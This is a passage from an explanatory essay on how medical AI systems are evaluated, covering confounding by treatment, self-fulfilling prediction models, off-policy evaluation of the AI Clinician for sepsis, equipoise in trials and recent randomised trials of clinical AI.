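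The drug companies' larger collections of records, covering more than 3,000 earlier patients, had not revealed the harm either, according to *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990). These patients were at high risk of dying anyway, so it took a fair comparison group to show that too many were dying.

The trial is the closest medical parallel to the rollouts that ended slotting in backgammon. In both cases, experts had a sensible theory and years of experience, but counting the results proved them wrong.

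Fewer than 1,500 patients were enough to show this because the harm was so large. A trial needs only about 360 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in deaths from 3.0% to 7.7%. If the drugs had raised deaths only to 3.3%, a trial would have needed about 53,000 in each group for the same chance. This trial would almost certainly have missed the harm, and doctors might still be prescribing the drugs to these patients.

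The deaths also don't show which individual prescriptions were fatal. The death rate in the placebo group suggests that about 22 of the 56 patients who had died on the drugs by the spring of 1989 would have died anyway, but nobody can say which. The deaths don't show that the drugs were wrong for everyone either, and the regulator continued to allow them for immediately life-threatening rhythms, which the trial had not studied.

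### Who chooses the outcome

Death is the medical outcome closest to checkmate, because people can agree that it has happened without an expert panel, but researchers still have to decide which deaths to count. The main outcome in the heart trial was death from an irregular rhythm, so someone had to judge the cause of each death. Counting every death avoids that judgement but adds noise, because most deaths during a mammography trial are from causes other than breast cancer.

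Patients also care about more than staying alive. *Evaluating Food and Drug Administration approved gastrointestinal cancer drugs* looked at 39 trials with survival as a main outcome. The drugs typically added about two months of life. Twelve of the trials reported that patients' quality of life improved, 23 found no improvement, and 4 published nothing about it.

Suppose one treatment gives a patient 14 months of life, mostly in a nursing home and in some pain, and another gives 12 months at home. One way to compare them is to multiply the months by a weight for quality of life, where 1 means full health. If the patient gives the nursing home a weight of 0.6 and home a weight of 0.8, the treatments score 8.4 and 9.6, so the shorter life at home is better. If the patient raises the nursing home's weight to 0.7, the scores are 9.8 and 9.6, and the longer life is better. A larger trial could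 measure the months more exactly, but it couldn't determine the weights, because they depend on what the patient wants.

AlphaGo could ignore its margin of victory because a win by any margin counts the same in Go. In medicine, somebody has to choose the system's goal, and a developer may well choose whatever the hospital already records. The World Economic Forum's *Meaningful Outcomes Determine the Winners of the Health AI Race* (2026) warns that health systems risk optimising "what is easiest to count", and that the people who define AI's value are often furthest from its consequences. It proposes starting from what patients and front-line staff consider important.

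That would probably lead to better choices of outcome, but patients would still disagree with one another. An AI system trained only to maximise survival would recommend the 14 months to everyone. Researchers can avoid imposing one set of weights by reporting survival, pain and independence separately. But if one system does better on survival and another on independence, neither is better overall until a patient says which outcome matters more.

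## How treatment distorts recorded outcomes

Hospitals have outcome records for millions of patients, far more than any trial could enrol, but each record shows only what happened under the treatment the patient received. Researchers can't replay a patient's case under another treatment, as testers can replay a position in Go. They have to compare different patients, whom doctors usually had reasons to treat differently.

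Suppose an illness kills 20% of high-risk patients without treatment and 5% with it, and kills 8% of low-risk patients without treatment. Doctors treat all the high-risk patients and nobody else. Out of 1,000 patients in each group, 50 high-risk and 80 low-risk patients die. A model trained on these records will correctly predict that high-risk patients die less often. If the hospital then used the model to decide who could safely go without treatment, it would choose the high-risk group, and their deaths would rise from 50 to 200.

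The records also understate the treatment's benefit. The treated patients' death rate was only 3 percentage points lower than the untreated patients', although the treatment had lowered it by 15 points. If a weaker treatment only halved the high-risk patients' death rate, to 10%, treated patients would die more often than untreated ones, and the treatment would look harmful despite saving 100 lives.

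This is confounding by treatment, which arises because the treated patients differed from the untreated ones and treatment changed what happened to them. Collecting more records doesn't help, because with a million patients of each kind, the hospital would just measure the misleading 5% and 8% more precisely. Developers who train medical AI on treatments and their results, as Kaul and Khurshid propose, have to deal with this problem wherever doctors chose the treatment.

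### Why asthma looked protective

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what went wrong. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of records, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5.

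Another program in the project produced rules that people could read, and one of them was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. A hospital that followed this rule would have sent them home. The pattern in the records was real, but hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. According to Caruana and colleagues, the treatment there was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

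The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, but they couldn't read the networks to find out what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have looked safe because they received aggressive treatment. So the researchers chose to use logistic regression on patients instead, although it was less accurate. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the number responsible and change it.

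Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues applied a new kind of model to the records of 14,199 of these patients. The model adds up separate risk scores for each fact about a patient and for a few pairs of facts, so a doctor can inspect and edit each score. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843. It also assigned lower risk to patients with asthma, and to those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that the patients with lung disease or chest pain also got earlier and more aggressive care.

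An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the problem. The asthma pattern was real, so a model that uses it should predict deaths in the same hospitals slightly better than one an expert has corrected. Whether the pattern is an error depends on what the model is for. In slides from a talk, Caruana (2022) calls the original model good for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under normal care, but says it needs repair before it is used to guide treatment.

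Doctors can delete the asthma score or make it positive, but they can't work out the right number from the records. In earlier slides, Caruana (2017) says that collecting the correct data for asthma would be unethical, presumably because some patients with asthma would have to go without the extra care. Another explanation for the pattern, also from the slides, is that people with asthma often seek help sooner.

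Both explanations are inferences, and treatment may not account for the whole pattern. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* compares intensive care patients with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Within 28 days, 21.6% of the 125 patients with stable asthma died, compared with 34.4% of the 2,327 without asthma. Admission to intensive care can't explain that difference, since all the patients were admitted. But sepsis is not pneumonia, and the patients with asthma may have been younger or less ill when they arrived, so the study is a reason for caution but doesn't refute either explanation.

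### Accurate predictions that do harm

A hospital might introduce a model and then check whether its predictions remain accurate. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a model can pass this check while harming patients. They use two definitions:

- A model is self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it to choose treatments.
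- A model is harmful to a group of patients if their outcomes are worse under the new way of choosing treatments than under the old one.

In the paper's main example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for patients who are likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now withholds it from the patients it would help most.

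To see what happens to the AUC, suppose there are 1,000 patients with each kind of tumour, and radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing ones.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: alive at six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 600 | 400 | 0.60 |
| Only slow-growing tumours | 600 | 200 | 0.71 |

The new policy causes 200 more deaths within six months, and the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The AUC rises because the model predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours would do badly, and withholding treatment made them do worse.

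Conversely, treatment can make a helpful model look bad. Suppose the hospital in the first example initially treats nobody, and 200 high-risk and 80 low-risk patients die. A model that learns from those records ranks the two groups correctly, with an AUC of 0.62. Doctors then treat everyone the model calls high-risk, and deaths in that group fall to 50. Total deaths drop from 280 to 130, but the model's AUC falls to 0.44, which is worse than guessing, so a hospital that judged the model only by its AUC would withdraw it even though it was saving lives.

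van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when each result occurs in a simple setting. The model uses one yes-or-no fact about the patient, doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients doesn't change. Doctors now treat only patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold. If the outcome is a good one, such as survival, and the treatment doesn't reduce its chance in any group, then the model is always self-fulfilling. This is true however accurate it was to begin with.

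Only one group's treatment changes in this setting, so the AUC rises if the gap between the groups widens and falls if it narrows. Whether a change in AUC is good depends on which group's treatment changed.

| Whom doctors treat under the model | Before the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone treated | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one treated | Benefit | Harm |
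| Patients at high risk | Everyone treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one treated | Harm | Benefit |

Another common check is calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk of death actually die. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for choosing treatments. If 20% of those patients still die once doctors use the model, either doctors treat them as before or the change in treatment made no difference.

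The proofs leave out much of what happens in real hospitals, where models use many facts and past treatment varied from patient to patient. A hospital therefore can't rely on the table to show that a new model is safe, and van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend it only for investigating models already in use. But the problem can arise in ordinary conditions. In their simulations, some harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUC without extreme treatment effects. Doctors also sometimes treat patients less aggressively when the predicted outcome is poor. For example, they use the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer partly to spare patients with a poor prognosis from treatment that seems futile.

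Resignation in games can hide mistakes in the same way, so AlphaGo Zero had to play a tenth of its training games to the end. The medical equivalent would be to continue treating a random tenth of the patients who the model predicted would not recover.

### Patients nobody tested

Sometimes a record contains no outcome. If nobody tests a patient for a blocked artery, the patient has no recorded diagnosis, whether or not an artery is blocked.

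Suppose 1,000 people come to a hospital with chest pain and 1,000 with nausea, and 10% of each group have a blocked artery. Doctors test 500 of the people with chest pain and find 50 blockages. They test only 50 of those with nausea. If they choose those 50 at random, they should find about 5.

A developer could count everyone without a diagnosis as healthy. Blocked arteries would then seem to affect 5% of people with chest pain and 0.5% of those with nausea, a tenfold difference due only to whom the doctors tested. Leaving out the untested people would give the correct 10% for both groups, but only because the doctors chose at random. In practice, they would test the people with nausea who looked worst, and might find 20 blockages among the 50 they tested. The developer's estimate for nausea would be 40%, four times too high.

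The missing diagnoses also make it hard to test a system that is better than the doctors. If it correctly warns about a person with nausea whom nobody tested, the first method counts the warning as a false alarm, and the second ignores it. These are the cases where the system could have improved on the doctors' decisions.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer avoided this problem by counting deaths and serious heart trouble in the 30 days after each visit. But treatment affects those events, so using them in place of diagnoses brings back confounding by treatment.

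Missing measurements cause a related problem. In the pneumonia records, a zero for a blood test of kidney function usually meant that nobody had done the test or that someone had assumed a normal result. Caruana and colleagues found that their model predicted a lower risk for patients with a zero, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look well. Heart rate was recorded as zero for 91% of patients and never as a value between 40 and 120, the range that includes nearly every healthy adult. A model trained only to predict deaths can therefore learn part of the doctors' opinion from the gaps in the records. If the hospital started testing everyone, the model would lose that information.

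### Scoring a new policy on old records

A policy is a rule for choosing a treatment, given what the doctor knows about the patient. Off-policy evaluation uses records that doctors made under an old policy to estimate how well a new one would work. The usual method gives extra weight to patients whose treatment matched the new policy.

Suppose doctors gave a drug to 200 of 1,000 similar patients, and 20 of them died. Of the 800 who didn't get it, 160 died. A new policy would give the drug to everyone. To estimate the death rate under that policy, each treated patient gets a weight of 5, representing themselves and four untreated patients, and each untreated patient gets a weight of zero. The estimate is 20 × 5 / 1,000, or 10%.

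In general, the estimate for n patients is

value of the new policy ≈ (1/n) × Σ wᵢUᵢ,

where Uᵢ is how well things turned out for patient i, and the weight wᵢ is

wᵢ = [π(a₁|s₁) / π₀(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) / π₀(a₂|s₂)] × … 

with one fraction for each decision about that patient. Here s is the patient's condition at the time of the decision and a is the treatment the doctor chose. The top of each fraction is the probability that the new policy, π, would choose that treatment, and the bottom is the probability that doctors chose it under the old policy, π₀. In the example there was one decision, and a treated patient's weight was 1 / 0.2 = 5.

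The formula works only if some patients received the treatment the new policy recommends. If doctors treat every high-risk patient, no record shows what happens to such a patient without treatment, and no weight can make up for that.

#### Why long treatments defeat it

Intensive care involves many decisions, and the chances of matching the new policy multiply across them. Suppose there are 20 decisions, and the doctor's choice has a one-half chance of matching each time. The chance that all 20 match is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in 1,050,000. A million records should therefore include about one patient whose whole treatment followed the new policy.

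That patient's weight would be 2²⁰, or about 1,050,000, and everyone else's would be zero. The formula would estimate a survival rate of 105% if the patient lived and 0% if the patient died.

Weighted importance sampling, a common variant, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. That rules out impossible answers such as 105%, but with one matching patient the estimate is still either 100% or 0%. Even when many patients match, uneven weights can waste most of the data. If one of 1,000 patients has a weight of 1,000 and the others each have a weight of 1, the estimate is about as unreliable as one from four equally weighted patients.

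*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) uses sepsis treatment to illustrate the problem and tests four modern versions of the method. When the only result is whether the patient survived, the patient's whole sequence of treatments has to match what the algorithm would have chosen. Few patients therefore get any weight, and the estimates vary widely.

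### The AI Clinician

Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give and when. In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues reported in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that a program had learned to choose treatments with a higher estimated value than those doctors chose.

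The AI Clinician used reinforcement learning, as AlphaGo Zero did, with a reward of +100 if a patient survived and −100 if the patient died. But it couldn't experiment. It learned from 80% of a set of 17,083 intensive care admissions at one teaching hospital, in these steps:

1. Komorowski and colleagues divided each patient's stay into periods of four hours and recorded 48 facts about each period, such as vital signs and laboratory results.
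2. They sorted the patients' conditions into 750 groups, or states, and the treatments into 25 options, made up of five dose levels for fluids and five for vasopressors.
3. They counted how often each treatment in each state led to each other state, to death or to discharge, leaving out changes that occurred fewer than five times.
4. From these counts, they calculated which treatment in each state gave the highest expected reward.

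They built 500 versions and used the remaining 20% of the admissions to choose the one with the best lower limit on its estimated value. They then used weighted importance sampling to test it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units. The AI policy's median estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. On average, it recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while the doctors gave them 17% of the time.

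If we ignore the program's slight preference for earlier rewards, those values correspond to death rates of about 8% and 22%. An improvement that large should make a reader suspicious because, according to the paper, all attempts to develop new sepsis treatments over the previous 10 to 15 years had failed.

The paper's other main finding was that patients died least often when their doctors' doses were close to the AI's. This is weak evidence that the AI's doses were better. When patients are recovering well, the doctor and the AI may both choose little or no treatment, so their doses match. When patients are deteriorating in an unusual way, the doctor may try something the AI wouldn't. Death rates would then rise with the gap between the doctor's dose and the AI's, even if the doses had no effect on survival.

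#### The policy of giving no drugs

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) challenged the result in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. When they tried to reproduce it, a policy of never giving either treatment usually scored higher than the doctors.

The weaker treatment from the start of this section shows how that can happen. Doctors treat 1,000 high-risk patients, of whom 100 die, and leave 1,000 low-risk patients untreated, of whom 80 die. The overall death rate is 9%. Weighted importance sampling evaluates a policy of treating nobody by giving every treated patient a weight of zero. Only the low-risk patients remain, so the estimated death rate is 8%. Treating nobody therefore looks better than the doctors' policy, but it would raise the death rate from 9% to 14%.

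Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agreed that the method evaluates a no-drug policy only on the healthiest patients, but denied that this explained the AI's score. They argued that if it did, the AI would mostly recommend no drugs, whereas it recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. They also pointed out that Jeter and colleagues had built a different model from only 5,366 patients, who had all received both treatments.

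These are fair objections to the attempted reproduction. The reply also shows that the AI had not simply learned to withhold drugs. But it doesn't show that the AI's own score was accurate, because a policy that gives drugs can still match the doctors mainly on patients who were going to do well.

In the reply, Komorowski and colleagues also reported using their model to simulate 2.5 million patients who received the treatments that doctors normally chose. The simulated death rate was 22.47%, almost exactly the real 22.5%. This match shows that the model could reproduce what had already happened, but not that it could predict what would happen under the AI's policy.

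The reply also reports that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the treatment the AI recommended. In the other 237 states, 5% or fewer had, so a single matching decision there multiplies a patient's weight by about 20 or more. A typical record contained about 14 decisions.

The AI Clinician's developers never presented it as ready for patients. In the reply, they call it a proof of concept that is "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device, and say it needs prospective testing.

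#### Later work

*Trajectory Inspection* (2020) proposes another way to check such systems, in which clinicians examine individual simulated patients to find flaws in a model. The paper notes that some people call these simulations "roll-outs". In backgammon, the rules of the game determine who wins a rollout, but here a model trained on the same distorted records predicts whether the simulated patient lives.

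Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment in a safety assessment of the AI Clinician. Testers don't need to know what would have happened to the patient to check whether a program recommends something clinicians consider dangerous. This check can catch some bad recommendations, but it relies on expert judgement and can't show that the program is better than doctors.

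Confidence in off-policy scores for sepsis has not recovered. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* warns that a program that never treated critically ill patients could get a misleadingly high score, and cites research in which leading methods failed to distinguish obviously good policies from obviously bad ones. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, concludes that most of these programs' recommendations should be treated as hypotheses to test rather than instructions.

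The most informative recent test combines old records with a new experiment. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) evaluated a newer model on 6,928 patients. Its recommendations were better overall than the doctors' decisions, as estimated by weighted importance sampling. But its estimated value was lower than the doctors' in two kinds of complex case, those in which the reasonable treatments varied widely and those in which several organ systems gave abnormal results. These differences could have been due to chance.

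In one study, 228 American critical care physicians each received up to six complex cases, and a panel of five sepsis experts rated the possible treatments.

| How the decision was made | Share the panel rated optimal |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 47.1% |
| Always following the AI's recommendation | 31.8% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's recommendation | 56.3% |

Physicians who saw the AI's recommendation did much better than they would have by always following it. When the advice was poor, they often chose a dose close to the recommended one, and these doses were usually better than those further away. But their advantage over physicians without AI was not statistically significant.

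The panel's ratings are expert opinions, so this experiment has the weaknesses of any agreement score. Still, the ratings and the off-policy estimates both suggest that the model was weakest in complex cases, where Sivaraman and colleagues think doctors most need help. The experiment also shows a limit of off-policy evaluation that better statistics wouldn't remove, because the estimates assumed that doctors would always follow the model and the doctors in this experiment didn't.

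### What adjustment can recover

Researchers can remove some of the distortion by comparing treated and untreated patients who were otherwise alike. Suppose a treatment halves the death rate, from 20% to 10% among high-risk patients and from 8% to 4% among low-risk patients. Doctors give it to most of the high-risk patients and a few of the low-risk ones.

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | 80 of 800 died | 40 of 200 died |
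| Low-risk patients | 8 of 200 died | 64 of 800 died |
| Overall death rate | 8.8% | 10.4% |
| Adjusted death rate | 7% | 14% |

The overall rates make the treatment look nearly useless, because most of the treated patients were high-risk. To adjust for this, researchers calculate the death rate within each risk group and then average the groups according to their share of all patients:

death rate if everyone got treatment t = Σ P(z) × (death rate among patients in group z who got t).

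The two groups are the same size, so the adjusted rates are (10% + 4%) / 2 = 7% with treatment and (20% + 8%) / 2 = 14% without. The adjustment recovers the true effect.

Off-policy weights give the same answer. Under a policy of treating everyone, each treated high-risk patient gets a weight of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 and each treated low-risk patient gets 1 / 0.2 = 5. The estimated death rate is (80 × 1.25 + 8 × 5) / 2,000, or 7%.

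#### Emulating a trial

Careless comparisons of treated and untreated patients can introduce further errors. Suppose 1,000 patients enter intensive care and 100 die in the first two days. On the third day, doctors give a useless drug to half of the remaining 900. Later, 45 patients in each half die. A researcher who compares everyone who got the drug with everyone who didn't will find death rates of 45 in 450 (10%) and 145 in 550 (26%). The drug seems to cut the death rate by more than half, but only because patients had to survive two days to receive it.

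Researchers can avoid such errors with target-trial emulation. Before looking at the results, they write down the randomised trial they would run if they could, including who can enter, which treatments it compares, when follow-up starts and what outcome it counts. They then follow that plan as closely as the records allow. In this example, they might admit only patients who were alive on the third day and start counting deaths from then. Both groups would have a death rate of 10%, and the drug would correctly appear useless.

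Planning the comparison this way prevents mistakes that the researchers would otherwise introduce themselves. It can also show that they can't answer the question from the records, for instance because doctors gave every eligible patient the same treatment. The researchers still have to adjust for differences between the patients, and they can only adjust for those that someone recorded.

#### The assumption nobody can test

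Adjustment, off-policy evaluation and target-trial emulation usually assume that the records include every factor that affected both the treatment and the outcome. Statisticians call this the assumption of no unmeasured confounders. In Weisenthal's example, a study of statins would violate it if the records left out patients' socioeconomic status.

In the last table, 10% of the high-risk patients who were treated died, compared with 20% of those who were not. One explanation is that the treatment halves the risk. Another is that it does nothing, but doctors avoided giving it to patients who looked frail and didn't record why. Suppose frail patients die 30% of the time and the others 5%, whether or not they are treated. If 20% of the treated patients and 60% of the untreated ones were frail, the death rates would again be 10% and 20%.

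The two explanations produce identical records, so no analysis can tell them apart, however many patients the records include. Researchers can work out how large a hidden difference would need to be to explain the results. In this case, frailty would have to be three times as common among untreated patients. They can then ask doctors whether that is plausible, but the answer is again an expert's opinion. Assigning the treatment at random would show which explanation is right, because a coin toss doesn't depend on how frail a patient looks.

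## Ethical limits on experiments with patients

Choosing a patient's treatment at random is an experiment on a person, and that limits what researchers may try. AlphaGo Zero could try any legal move and lose millions of practice games without harming anyone. A clinic that learned by the same trial and error would have to give some patients treatments that every doctor believed to be bad, record how many died, and keep the treatments that worked.

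The medical equivalent of move 37 would be a treatment that experts consider a mistake but that works better than the one they would choose. Suppose an AI system disagrees with all the experts about how to treat 100 kinds of patient and is right about 60 of them. A Go program could try 100 such moves, lose some games, and keep the 60 good ones. In medicine, finding the 40 bad treatments would mean harming patients, and the doctors would have expected all 100 to do harm.

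### What randomisation restores

Researchers can't hold everything else equal the way testers can in a game, but they can assign patients to treatments at random. If 40% of patients are frail, two randomly chosen groups of 1,000 will each contain 400 frail patients, give or take 30, even if nobody records frailty or knows that it matters.

Randomisation makes the groups alike only at the start. Genin and Grote (2021), in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, discuss what can go wrong afterwards. Doctors without the AI may work harder because they know researchers are comparing them with a machine, which is called the John Henry effect. In one trial of a system for spotting growths in the bowel, researchers tried to prevent this by giving the comparison group a sham AI.

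Doctors also differ in skill, and several early trials involved only four to eight of them. If three senior and three junior doctors take part and three of the six are randomly assigned the AI, there is a one in ten chance that all the seniors end up in the same group. That could distort the result in either direction, because senior doctors tend to do better anyway but may gain less from the AI's advice.

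### What researchers need before they can randomise

Researchers may assign patients to treatments at random only if nobody already knows which treatment is better. *Evidence-based uncertainty* defines this condition, called equipoise, as genuine, rational uncertainty about whether one of the treatments is superior. Equipoise reconciles the researcher's duty to gain knowledge that will help future patients with the doctor's duty to give the present patient the best available care, because random assignment then doesn't knowingly give anyone the worse treatment.

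Patients must also agree to take part, an independent committee must approve the plan, and someone must be able to stop the trial if it is doing harm. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, describes one example, a 2025 trial of AI advice in 16 Kenyan clinics. Research assistants obtained written consent before each consultation, and 322 of 10,913 eligible patients declined. An ethics committee, two county governments and a national commission approved the study. An independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial.

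These protections also limit what a trial can show. The Kenyan researchers excluded patients who needed emergency care and those too impaired to consent, so the results don't cover some of the people for whom a decision matters most. There is also no settled view of what patients need to understand. *Ethical Considerations in the Design and Conduct of Clinical Trials* reports that people who had worked on trials of AI eye screening were unsure how to apply the usual principles on consent and on weighing benefits against risks.

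Boards usually set their stopping limits in advance, for the same reason that Fishtest uses a sequential test. The Kenyan trial had no rule for stopping early if the AI proved successful, because the system only advised clinicians and didn't manage patients.

### Advice that every expert rejects

In *Learning health systems, clinical equipoise and the ethics of response adaptive randomisation*, the ethicist Alex John London (2017) argues from equipoise that if it would be wrong to simply give a patient treatment C when a better one is available, it is also wrong to assign treatment at random with C as a possible outcome, however small the chance. On this view, researchers can test a treatment only if at least a reasonable minority of experts would recommend it.

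Ethical limits make it hard to prove that an AI system is better than doctors. Researchers can easily get permission to test advice that experts already accept, but success would show only that the system applies existing knowledge well. The best evidence of superior judgement would be the success of advice that all experts reject, but researchers are not allowed to test such advice on patients.

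Researchers could give some heart attack survivors a placebo instead of the heart-rhythm drugs because cardiologists disagreed about whether such patients needed them. If every cardiologist had been convinced that the drugs saved lives, the rule would have forbidden the placebo group, and therefore the trial that proved the drugs deadly. London acknowledges that minority opinions sometimes turn out to be correct.

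#### Uncertainty across the profession

Charles Fried, who introduced the concept of equipoise in the 1970s, required the individual investigator to be uncertain which treatment was better. That requirement would block many useful trials. London's example is high-dose chemotherapy with a bone marrow transplant for advanced breast cancer. Many doctors were sure it was better than standard chemotherapy, and others thought it more likely to do harm. Few were uncertain, so under Fried's rule most could not have run a trial to find out.

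In 1987 Benjamin Freedman proposed that honest disagreement among experts is enough to justify a randomised trial. If some competent doctors would give a patient treatment A and others would give B, the patient could receive either one in ordinary care, depending on the clinic. Randomising between them therefore adds no exposure beyond what ordinary care could involve. London, Kane and Kimmelman (2023) argue in *Varieties of Community Uncertainty and Clinical Equipoise* that expert judgement also serves to ensure that the trial will produce information worth having.

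Freedman's version allows trials of much of the advice that an individual doctor would reject. Unpopular advice could also qualify, since evidence from old records might persuade a few experts and so create the disagreement that a trial needs. Fan Hui came round to move 37 during the game, after AlphaGo had played it, whereas some experts would have to accept a medical system's advice before anyone could test it on patients.

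Equipoise also depends on how doctors will use the system. *Ethical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence to Select Embryos in In Vitro Fertilization* (2021) argues that it is very hard to tell whether equipoise exists for black-box programs that choose embryos. One would need to know whether clinics would use the program for every choice or only difficult ones, whether staff would always follow it, and which patients its published accuracy applied to.

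Another reply is that equipoise is too strict a requirement, and that informed patients should be free to volunteer for a treatment their doctors think worse. London answers that even if research must sometimes rely on altruism, it shouldn't rely on more than necessary. That is a reason to prefer trials in equipoise where possible, but it is less convincing for a treatment that researchers could test in no other way.

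#### Trials limited to disputed choices

When the AI and the doctor agree, the patient gets the same treatment in either group and adds mostly noise to the comparison. *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs* describes how researchers comparing two diagnostic tests avoid this by giving every patient both tests and randomising only those whose results conflict.

Testing only the cases where the AI and the doctors disagree can greatly reduce the number of patients a trial needs. Suppose they agree about 90% of patients, of whom 10% die. Among the disputed 10%, the death rate is 20% when the doctors' choice is followed and 15% when the AI's is. An ordinary trial would compare overall death rates of 11% and 10.5%, and would need about 60,000 patients in each group for 80% power. A trial of the disputed cases would need about 900 in each group. Researchers could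 find those 1,800 patients by screening about 18,000.

*Diagnostic randomized controlled trials* raises several objections. Staff would know that the two results conflicted, which could affect how they treated the patient. Doctors and patients might be reluctant to join. Patients with conflicting results may also differ from everyone else, so the findings might not apply more widely.

Such a trial is harder to justify when an AI and a doctor disagree, because the doctor believes one of the two options is wrong. Researchers could show each disputed case to other specialists, without revealing which option came from the AI, and randomise only if some of them would choose the AI's option. This would satisfy Freedman's rule, but it would also exclude the cases most like move 37, where no specialist would choose that option.

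#### Running the system silently

A hospital can first run a system silently, recording its output without showing it to the people treating the patient. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation spent 2024 checking the output of a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate within 12 hours. The model went live in May 2025. Silent running suits predictions well because no doctor acts on them, so they can't change the treatment and distort the test.

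Silent testing, in which a system's recommendations are recorded but not shown to doctors, is less useful for treatment advice. If the system recommends a drug that no doctor gives, the records will show what happened to those patients without the drug, but not what would have happened with it. The records also show how often the system and the doctors disagree, and whether some doctors already do what it recommends. That can help researchers decide whether a trial would be in equipoise, meaning that experts are uncertain which treatment is better.

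Researchers can also present doctors with disputed advice about written cases. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) gave clinicians written descriptions of sepsis cases, chosen because the AI Clinician's advice differed substantially from what doctors had done. Because the cases were written, Sivaraman and colleagues measured only simulated health outcomes and did not register the experiment as a clinical trial. Such a study cannot harm patients, but since it treats none, it shows how doctors respond to surprising advice and not whether the advice is right.

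### Trials that followed the patients

Early randomised trials of medical AI mostly measured intermediate results, such as whether doctors found more bowel growths. *When Medical AI Is Lifesaving* (Topol, 2024) reviewed all 88 published trials and found none designed mainly to reduce deaths. The first such trial, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), was published the same week in Taiwan. An AI system read hospital patients' heart tracings and warned the doctor when it predicted a high risk of death.

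Larger trials have followed. One, summarised in NEJM Journal Watch, tested CONCERN, a model that warns hospital staff when a patient may be deteriorating. *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that analyses brain scans, classifies the cause of a stroke and recommends treatment. In the Kenyan trial, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o read what clinicians typed during a consultation and commented on their diagnosis and treatment.

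| System | What researchers randomised | Patients | Main outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-tracing alerts, Taiwan | Patients | 15,965 | Death within 90 days | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| CONCERN, two health systems | 74 hospital units | about 60,000 admissions | Death in hospital | 0.55% | 0.95% |
| Stroke system, China | 77 hospitals | 21,603 | New stroke, heart attack or vascular death within 3 months | 2.9% | 3.9% |
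| GPT-4o advice, Kenya | 103 clinicians | 9,347 | Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% | 2.0% |

The differences in the first three rows were statistically significant. The Kenyan one was not.

#### Warnings

The Taiwanese result corresponds to about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, the benefit was mainly among patients whose tracings the AI had classified as high-risk, where the death rate was about 31% lower. A real effect should appear in this group, since the other patients' doctors received no warning.

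However, the AI only identified which patients were in danger, and the doctors decided what to do about it. Such a warning can save lives only if it changes the patient's care. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, another trial, tested a system that looks for weak pumping of the heart. Doctors who received its reports ordered heart ultrasounds for 17.1% of patients, and the others ordered them for 17.3%. Deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly, at 4.3% and 4.5%.

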